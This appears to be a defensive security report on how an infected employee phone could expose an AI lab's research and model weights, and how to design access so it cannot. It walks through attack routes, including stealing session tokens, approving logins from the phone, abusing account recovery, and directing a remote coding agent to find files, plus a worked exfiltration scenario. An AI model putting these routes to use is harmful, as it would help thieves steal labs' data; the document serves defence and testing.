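A server accepts a session token as proof that the user has already logged in, so an attacker who copies the token may skip the password and any second check. The Russian group APT29 has attacked outdated iPhones with exploits that steal cookies containing these tokens. Tokens expire, and some services accept them only from a registered device, but an attacker with full control of a registered phone may be able to use those services from it.

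One-time codes are supposed to stop someone who has stolen a password, but they fail if the attacker can read them. Reading them takes much less access than control of the kernel. Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* describes spyware on a phone that Russian authorities had returned to its owner. The spyware came inside a doctored copy of a real app and requested permission to read text messages and record the screen, which would be enough to see most codes.

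Many companies ask staff to approve a login by tapping a prompt on their phone. An attacker who already has the password can start a login elsewhere and may be able to approve it from the compromised phone. Some apps make the user type in a number shown on the login screen. This keeps people from approving a stranger's login by habit, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the phone and can see both screens. A fingerprint or face check by a separate chip is harder to get past, though the attacker could try to trick the owner into completing it.

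A second login check adds protection only if an attacker has to defeat it separately from the first. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of getting an engineer's password without infecting the phone that approves the engineer's logins, and a 1% chance of infecting that phone. If these are independent, their chance of doing both is 0.05%. If the phone also stores the password, infecting it is enough, and their chance rises to 1%, which is twenty times as high. These figures are invented, but storing the password on the phone that approves logins always makes the account easier to break into.

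A passkey replaces the password with a secret key that the device uses to prove the owner's identity. It works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture it. But Apple's and Google's password managers normally sync passkeys between a person's devices, so the key isn't locked inside one chip, and someone who controls an unlocked phone may be able to copy it. TriangleDB took cryptographic keys and certificates from the keychain, where iPhones also keep passkeys, though Kaspersky does not mention passkeys among the stolen data. Syncing can also put a work passkey on a home tablet that the employer doesn't know about.

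Account recovery can bypass all of these protections, because it exists for people who have lost their password or key. A reset link may come by email and a code by text message, and a help desk may call the number on file. An attacker who controls the phone could read the link and the code, and might be able to answer the call. The doctored app that Citizen Lab examined also requested permission to answer calls. If a lab will replace an administrator's hardware security key after one phone call, the administrator's account is only as safe as the phone.

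### Coding agents that take orders from a phone

Engineers can now use their phones to direct AI agents that write and run code on other machines. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* describes a feature that connects the company's phone app to Claude Code, its coding agent, on the user's own computer. The agent works with the files on that computer. Anthropic says users can also choose a code repository on the phone, describe a task and have an agent carry it out on cloud servers.

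When such a feature is on, someone who controls the phone can reach files that are not stored on it. The attacker would not need to know the lab's systems or file names, because they could ask the agent in plain English to find and summarise what they want. The agent would act with the engineer's permissions, so its activity might look like the engineer's normal work. The agent might refuse a request that is obviously theft, but a request to explain a training method is routine at an AI lab.

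An attacker can use Remote Control only while the engineer's computer is on, and the attacker's messages should appear in the session there, where the engineer might see them. Anthropic leaves Remote Control off for business customers until an administrator enables it, and a lab may have stricter settings for its own staff.

Internal AI tools that only answer questions carry a similar risk. According to a court filing that AsiaOne cites, the accused OpenAI engineer used one to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An attacker could ask the same questions from an employee's phone if the tool works on it.

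AsiaOne also reports that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

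### Stealing ideas and stealing weights

An attacker can steal ideas through the phone alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain in a few sentences. Experts at their workshop said an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

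Stealing a lab's unpublished methods could save a rival a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival who stole a year's worth of unpublished methods could in principle match the lab with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need, but it would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without doing any research, though they may learn less about how to build the next one.

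Model weights are much harder to steal through a phone because of where they are stored and how large they are. RAND's earlier framework for protecting weights has five security levels, and all but the first allow weights only on servers, not on laptops. OpenAI says its main code repository does not contain model weights.

A recording of a meeting is a much smaller file than a large AI model. The Triangulation microphone module compressed its recordings with Speex, a speech format, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. At 15 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for compressed speech, a three-hour meeting takes up about 20 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, more than most phones can hold. Over a mobile connection of 20 megabits per second, the meeting would upload in about eight seconds and the model in a little over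 nine days.

However, the attackers might use the tiny password or key that protects the weights to copy the file directly from the data centre, rather than send it through the phone. At 10 gigabits per second, that would take about 27 minutes. The file's size protects it only if the lab notices or limits such a large transfer.

To read a model's weights, the attackers would have to use what they found on the phone to log in, then reach the right servers and gain permission to read the files. China says attackers completed the first part of such a route at its time centre, moving from an administrator's phone into the internal network, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

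Access to the weights should also require more than one person's login, so that one infected phone provides at most one approval. This helps less if attackers infect many phones at once, as they did at Kaspersky. Suppose they infect 50 of a lab's 1,000 phones at random, and ten employees can approve access to the weights. The chance that at least one of the ten has an infected phone is about 40%, and the chance that at least two do is about 9%. Attackers who know who the ten are would target them instead, and may well find their names in the chat messages on an infected phone.

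### Whose phone matters most

The value of a phone depends on its owner's work and on what the attackers are after.

| | Researcher without access to weights | Infrastructure administrator | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available at once | Unpublished methods, results of experiments, team discussions | Layout of the systems, security arrangements, known weaknesses | Strategy, business deals, dealings with governments |
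| Possible with further steps | Code and documents from other projects | Control of servers and other people's accounts, possibly the weights | Instructions to staff in the executive's name |
| Most useful to | A rival that trains its own models | A thief who wants to run the lab's model | A government that wants to predict the lab's decisions |

The administrator's phone is the most useful one for stealing model weights, as long as it can log in to important systems or approve a login. GCHQ chose Belgacom's maintenance engineers for the same kind of access. If the lab no longer uses phones for logins, the administrator's phone is much less useful for this, though it still reveals how the lab's defences work.

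A researcher's phone is the best target for stealing ideas. Senior researchers hear about more projects, but a junior one may be nearly as useful to an attacker if the lab lets all its researchers read most of its code and documents. A lab also has many researchers, so giving special protection only to executives and administrators leaves attackers many ways to learn its methods.

An executive's phone gives an attacker the broadest picture of the lab but usually less technical detail. Executives have little need for access to the model weights, and a lab can deny it to them. An attacker can also exploit an executive's authority, since an employee may hesitate to question an urgent message from the chief executive's real account. An assistant who manages the executive's calendar and email may have much of the same information on their phone, and the lab may not have thought to protect it.

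### Would a state choose an easier route?

A state that wants a lab's secrets could recruit an employee, attack a supplier or break into a laptop instead. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers see the alleged bugging as a reason for tighter limits on what staff can access. Anthropic says in its filing that people have sought jobs at the company under false identities. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human spies and informants the most important threat to a lab's ideas. They also rated attacks through third-party software as feasible for attackers at every skill level.

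These judgements come from only 20 experts, but they are plausible. An employee can explain what a document means and which results matter. A laptop may hold more of the lab's code than a phone does, and laptop exploits cost much less than iPhone exploits.

A state can afford phone exploits more easily than the brokers' price lists suggest. In RAND's framework, a standard operation by a leading intelligence service involves roughly 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. An iPhone exploit at Crowdfense's top price of $7 million would use up most of that budget. But such a service can run more than 100 of these operations a year, and if 20 of them share the exploit, it costs each one $350,000. The exploit would also cost less than 1% of the budget for a top-priority operation, which the framework puts at up to $1 billion.

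A phone is most clearly worth attacking when the state wants to know what people say to each other. A compromised phone can record a conversation over dinner, when a laptop would be closed in a bag. An informant hears only the meetings they attend, and recruiting one is risky because anyone the state approaches may report it. A phone attack avoids that risk, and if it fails, the target may never know that anyone tried.

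A state could also use an infected phone to help with other attacks. If it has an engineer's password but the lab requires logins to be approved on the engineer's phone, infecting that phone could let it approve the login itself. It could also search the phone for a possible informant, since private messages can show who is unhappy at work or short of money.

If a state wants only the model weights, and staff phones can't approve a login or direct an agent inside the lab, a supplier or an administrator's laptop is probably a better target. A compromised phone would still help the state choose which supplier or administrator to attack.

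## Designing lab access so that one phone cannot expose model weights

A lab that cannot rule out infected phones can still limit what they can do. A workable rule is to assume that attackers control some staff phones, and to arrange access so that no phone can reach the model weights, even with its owner's password. The rule includes the password because attackers may find it on the phone or get it through a fake login page.

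It is safer for a lab to give phones no part in access to model weights than to require approval on two different phones. Requiring two could stop an attacker who has infected only one, but attackers with a working exploit may infect dozens at once.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the security levels that people in the field commonly use to compare labs' protections. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

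| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop | Some measures that affect phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second login step, which may be a text message or an app |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | A hardware security key for all access to weights |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; unmanaged phones stay off the work network |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | No phones near the weights; hardware that limits outgoing data |
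| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network where nobody works alone |

Zero-click attacks on phones mostly come from attackers at levels 4 and 5, but the most useful measure against a stolen phone login, the hardware security key, already appears at level 2. The key works equally well no matter how much the attackers paid for their exploit. The higher levels are still necessary because the same attackers have other ways in.

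RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about each level above them. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve level 5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group that is drafting a standard for level 5, with more than 50 participants from labs, data centres, chip suppliers and national security.

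The labs are probably some way below that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on lab security, puts them at roughly level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which uses the company's own scale rather than RAND's, lists employees' phones among the devices attackers might compromise. But these protections were not meant to stop state hackers who target the company specifically. In 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledged that the world's best-resourced attackers may at some point target the company, and set a goal of greatly hardening its internal systems by July 2027. The public version omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers, which also keeps outsiders from judging those protections.

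### Logging in without a phone

The first design choice is how employees log in. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards agency, define three levels of confidence in a login. The highest requires two proofs of identity, one of which must be a secret key that software cannot copy out of the hardware that holds it. Codes and prompts on a phone do not meet this requirement. Even at the lower levels, NIST restricts codes sent over the telephone network and requires organisations that use them to plan a replacement.

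NIST also bars synced passkeys from the highest level, because syncing requires the key to leave its device. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* adds that attackers may target the cloud service that stores the keys, or its account recovery process. The agency still accepts synced passkeys at the middle level. They are much better than passwords for most purposes, but not secure enough for access to model weights.

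A lab can meet NIST's highest level and still break the design rule. A passkey that never leaves a phone's security chip can qualify, but an attacker who controls the phone might trick the owner into approving its use. The lab therefore needs to accept only separate hardware keys. When an employee registers a key, the server can request a signed statement of its make and model, called an attestation, and reject unapproved models. Checking only whether the key can sync would let the phone's own passkey through, because a passkey that stays on the chip does not sync.

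A hardware key usually requires a touch, which an attacker in another country cannot supply. Like a passkey, it also works only with the genuine website. Keys cost around $50 each, so giving two to each of 1,000 employees would cost about $100,000, a small fraction of the price of an iPhone exploit chain. However, people lose keys or leave them at home. Many keys also work with phones, so the lab has to block phone logins to sensitive systems. Otherwise, an employee could use the key to log in on an infected phone and give the attackers an open session.

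### Account recovery that no phone can complete

Careless account recovery can undo the protection of hardware keys. NIST's minimum rules let an organisation restore even a top-level account with one recovery code and one remaining login method, unless it originally checked the employee's identity to NIST's strictest standard. The code can be six digits in a text message and the login method can be a password, so anyone with the phone and the password has everything needed to recover the account.

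NIST requires the organisation to notify the account's owner, and for these accounts it must also send a letter. But an attacker who controls the phone could delete the electronic notice, and the letter might arrive days after the theft.

A lab can avoid relying on phones for account recovery by giving every employee a spare security key to keep in a different place from the first. Someone who loses both has to come to an office, where a security officer checks their identity and a colleague confirms it. NIST's strictest option adds a comparison of the employee's face or fingerprint with one recorded at an earlier visit. No code, call or email from a phone should replace the visit.

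Suppose 1,000 employees each have a main key and a spare, and 5% lose each key in a given year, independently of the other. About 50 people will lose their main key, but only two or three will lose both. For most employees, the spare removes the inconvenience of losing a key, though someone who works far from any office may lose a day or more to travel. At level 5, RAND is stricter and allows no recovery of the keys that protect the weights. A lab that loses the key to an encrypted copy loses that copy, so this rule is tolerable only if other copies exist.

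### Sessions that work only on a managed computer

Hardware security keys do not stop an attacker from copying a session token after login. NIST describes an emerging defence called device-bound session credentials. The computer stores a secret key, preferably in protected hardware, and the browser must repeatedly prove that it has access to that key. A token copied to another machine is therefore useless immediately or soon afterwards.

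The lab should issue tokens for sensitive systems only to computers it manages. Before each session, the server can check that the computer is registered, up to date and running the lab's monitoring software. At level 4, RAND recommends stripped-down computers, similar to Chromebooks, on which unusual activity is easier to notice.

Short sessions also help, but the recommended lengths differ greatly. NIST allows up to 12 hours at its highest level, with a new login after 15 minutes of inactivity. RAND recommends requiring a touch of the hardware key for each sensitive action, or at least for any action more than about a minute after the last touch. If an engineer performs 100 such actions a day and each touch takes five seconds, the touches add up to about eight minutes. NIST's limits are reasonable for email, but an attacker could do a lot of damage to a weight server in 12 hours.

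Taking access away from phones leaves attackers with only laptops to attack, which the lab can monitor and examine properly, unlike phones. Exploits for laptops cost less than exploits for phones, but engineers already use laptops to reach the servers, so the change gives attackers no new target.

### Keeping weight-related work off phones

Blocking direct logins from phones is not enough if an engineer's phone can direct a coding agent on a computer that is already logged in. The lab should turn off remote control on any computer that can reach the weights or the code protecting them. The same applies to chat bots that restart servers or change permissions when an employee sends them a message.

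Deciding whether to allow work chat on phones is harder. Removing it denies attackers years of messages about how the systems work, but employees still need to say they are late or ask where a meeting is. If the lab bans all work chat on phones, some of them will set up a group on a private app, where the lab has no control over what they write. A better compromise is to leave everyday chat on phones and make discussions of security, infrastructure and unpublished research available only on managed computers.

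Engineers on call at night also need to know when something breaks. The phone alert can be limited to a prompt to open their laptop, without naming the server or offering a button to fix it. Engineers then have to carry a laptop during on-call weeks, and repairs start a few minutes later than they would from a phone.

### Approval by two people on separate computers

An attacker can obtain even a managed computer and a hardware key, so access to the weights should require a second person's approval. Anthropic said in May 2025 that employees who need such access must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic described this as established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

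The second person should approve on a managed computer with their own hardware key, because approving by phone would bring back the device the lab was trying to exclude. The approval screen should show exactly what the colleague wants to do, on which server and for how long. For unusual requests, the second person should also speak to the colleague in person, in case an attacker is writing from the colleague's phone.

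RAND recommends stronger checks for the most dangerous actions. Copying the full weights, for instance to a new data centre, should require approval each time from several people, including a senior executive. At level 4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights should wait at least 24 hours, so that other staff have time to notice and block them. The delay prevents an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing a change and approving it in the same night.

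The main weakness of requiring approval is habit, since someone who approves 30 routine requests a day may barely read the next one. A lab can reduce the number of requests by giving researchers tools that let them run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. RAND suggests allowing at most 20 people to make copies.

### Limits on outgoing data

If attackers get through all these checks, the size of the weights still gives the lab some protection. At 1 gigabit per second, copying the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model takes about 4.4 hours, so attackers could finish overnight. If the lab limits outbound data to 1 gigabyte a day, the same copy takes 2,000 days, or about 5.5 years.

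A thief may not need the full file. RAND warns that models can still perform well when each parameter is cut to four bits, which would shrink this model to 0.5 terabytes. Part of a model may also be useful, so RAND advises labs to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) | One tenth (0.2 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
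| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 1.4 years | 6.6 months |
| 5% of the full size a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

These times protect the weights only if the lab finds the intruders before they finish copying. According to CNCERT's dates, the attackers at China's time centre had access to its computers for about 15 months. Intruders with that long inside a lab could take about 460 gigabytes at 1 gigabyte a day, which is nearly the whole four-bit copy. A lab that limits outgoing data therefore also needs alarms for unusual transfers.

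The limit also has to cover all accounts together. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the model. That is far above the 1% a year that RAND gives as an example of a total limit for this kind of access.

A low limit is easy to impose on a research server but not on a public service. If a chatbot sends a billion answers a day of 2 kilobytes each, it sends 2 terabytes a day, as much as the model itself. RAND would apply the limit separately to each protected set-up, which can be a single machine. If 10,000 set-ups share the traffic, each sends about 73 gigabytes a year, within the 5% that RAND suggests for level 4. But an attacker who controls many set-ups could take a different part of the model from each, so the lab also needs a gateway that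 passes only the model's answers, along with software that looks for output no human could read.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limits on data leaving a lab's systems. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits in 2025 and said it expected them eventually to make it very difficult to steal model weights undetected. Setting the limits also had a more immediate benefit, because Anthropic had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

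### Phones near sensitive rooms, and emergencies

RAND's security level 4 bans phones and other digital devices from the area around the machines that hold the weights. A lab can extend the ban to rooms where staff discuss unpublished methods or security. Phone lockers should be far enough from the door that the phones in them cannot pick up the conversation.

Banning phones from meetings is cheap but unpopular. Parents want their children's schools to be able to reach them, and some people use a phone to monitor a medical condition. A landline in the room and a receptionist who can pass on messages solve the first problem. For the second, the lab can provide a separate device or hold the meeting elsewhere. The ban has to apply to executives and visitors too, since one phone can record everyone.

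The lab also needs a way to communicate when it suspects attackers are reading its chat. It could use a small set of managed computers with separate accounts, or landlines with a printed list of numbers. Staff may call a colleague's ordinary phone to ask them to come to the office, but should not explain why or authorise anything on that call.

Emergency access is more dangerous than emergency communication. If the normal login system fails, administrators need another way in, and attackers may cause or fake a failure to use it. The lab can keep emergency hardware keys in two safes that different people control, and trigger an alarm whenever anyone uses one. RAND's level 5 puts security ahead of keeping the service running, even during a serious outage. A commercial lab will find that expensive, and should decide before an emergency how much downtime it can accept.

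### One infected phone under two designs

Suppose attackers infect an administrator's phone on Monday with an implant like TriangleDB. The lab and the timings are invented.

In the first design, the administrator approves logins by tapping the phone, which also holds the work password and chat. A second administrator, Dana, has to approve access to the weights, also by phone.

On Monday, the attackers copy the password and the chat history. On Tuesday, they search the messages and find the name of the weight server, Dana's role and the usual wording of a request. At 2 a.m. on Wednesday, they enter the password on their own computer and use the implant to approve the login. On Thursday, they hear through the microphone that the team is moving some files, and ask for access to help with the move. Dana sees a routine request from a real colleague and taps "approve". The attackers start copying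 at 11 that night, at 1 gigabit per second, and have all 2 terabytes before 3:30 a.m. on Friday, while the records show only an administrator working late.

In the **second design**, the phone neither approves logins nor holds sensitive chats. Administrators need hardware keys and managed computers, Dana approves requests on a computer, and only 1 gigabyte a day can leave the weight server.

The attackers infect the phone just as easily. They get private messages, contacts, locations and audio, and may find the work password if the administrator has saved it there. On Tuesday, they try the password from their own computer. The server refuses the login because it comes from an unrecognised computer without a hardware key, and the security team gets an alert. Cautious attackers would skip this attempt, so the lab cannot count on the warning. On Wednesday, they call the help desk from the administrator's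 number and report a lost key, but the help desk asks the administrator to come in. On Thursday, they send Dana a private message asking for quick approval. Dana finds no matching request in the approval system and walks over to the administrator's desk.

By Friday, the attackers have four days of recordings but cannot reach the weights from the phone. They have also learned when the administrator travels and where the laptop is, so they may attack the laptop next. If they take it over, they still have to get the administrator to touch the key and Dana to approve a request. Even if they manage both, they can copy only 7 gigabytes in a week, or 0.35% of the model.

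### What attackers can still get

The second design does little to protect ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a lab cannot lock ideas up as one digital object, and they identify 44 ways to steal them. Some of these require only an infected phone's microphone and camera. Keeping phones out of certain rooms helps, but researchers also talk in corridors, in restaurants and at home.

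Hardware keys also cannot stop people from using their own access under pressure. If attackers find compromising material on an engineer's phone, they could blackmail the engineer into logging in with the engineer's own key. The engineer would still need a second person's approval and face limits on outgoing data, so the lab should keep both controls after everyone has a hardware key. The lab should also make it easy for staff to report blackmail without losing their jobs. RAND recommends physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people with sensitive access, but only at level 5.

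### What the design costs, and how exceptions undo it

Waiting time is a larger burden than equipment. If staff make 20 requests a day for access to the weights and wait ten minutes for each approval, together they lose more than three hours a day. A 24-hour delay can hold up an urgent repair. Some research is affected more. RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work internally require full access to the weights and would not meet its level 3 rules. A lab would have to rewrite these tools or confine the work to an isolated room.

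The experts disagreed most about measures that slow people down. Some insisted that a lab could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A sensible starting point is hardware keys, in-person recovery and managed computers, because they block the phone's simplest routes to the weights and barely affect research. Strict data limits and isolated rooms take longer to build.

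People who find a rule inconvenient will ask for exceptions. An executive on a trip might want to approve requests by phone for a week, or a contractor might start work before a managed laptop arrives. If 1% of 1,000 accounts have an exception, an attacker can open ten accounts using only a compromised phone. Attackers who read staff chat messages on another phone may learn which ten.

Copies of the weights outside the protected servers are even worse, because none of the controls apply to them. A speaker in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Contractors are another common gap. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. This shows how people can use an outsider's access to bypass restrictions on a model, though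 reaching a model is not the same as stealing its weights. Anthropic had written a year earlier that it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

A lab will always have some exceptions to its access rules, but it can make each one expire automatically, name a person responsible for it and require the security team's approval. For access to the weights, it should allow no exception that involves a phone. An executive who is travelling can name a deputy instead.

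### Testing with a real phone

The lab can check the design by giving a team of outside testers a phone with the same apps, accounts and permissions as an administrator's, but without anyone's private messages. RAND already recommends, at level 3, that testers receive employee credentials so they can simulate an insider. Because this exercise assumes that someone has already broken into the phone, the lab unlocks it and gives the testers the owner's password, along with any stored passwords and session tokens that an implant could copy.

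The testers then have two weeks to reach the weights. They should try to log in, reset the account through the help desk, persuade a colleague to approve a request, and give orders to coding agents or chat bots. The help desk and the approvers should not know when the test is happening. A senior person has to know, so that the lab can stop the test if it threatens a real system. The lab should not punish anyone who is fooled.

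In a second round, the testers get 20 phones from different teams, including those of two people who can approve each other's requests. This would expose a design that is safe against one phone but not several. In a third round, the testers start inside the protected network with a 2-terabyte dummy file and try to send it out. The lab records how much of the file leaves before the security team notices and stops the transfer.

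The lab should treat any route from a phone to the weights as a failure, even if the testers needed luck or a careless colleague. It should also record which attempts triggered an alert, because a blocked attack that nobody notices gives the attackers time to try something else. One successful defence is limited evidence. If a hidden route exists and each exercise has a 50% chance of finding it, three independent exercises have a 12.5% chance of all missing it. The lab should repeat the test with different testers, and do so again whenever it changes its login system, adds an AI tool or grants a group an exception.
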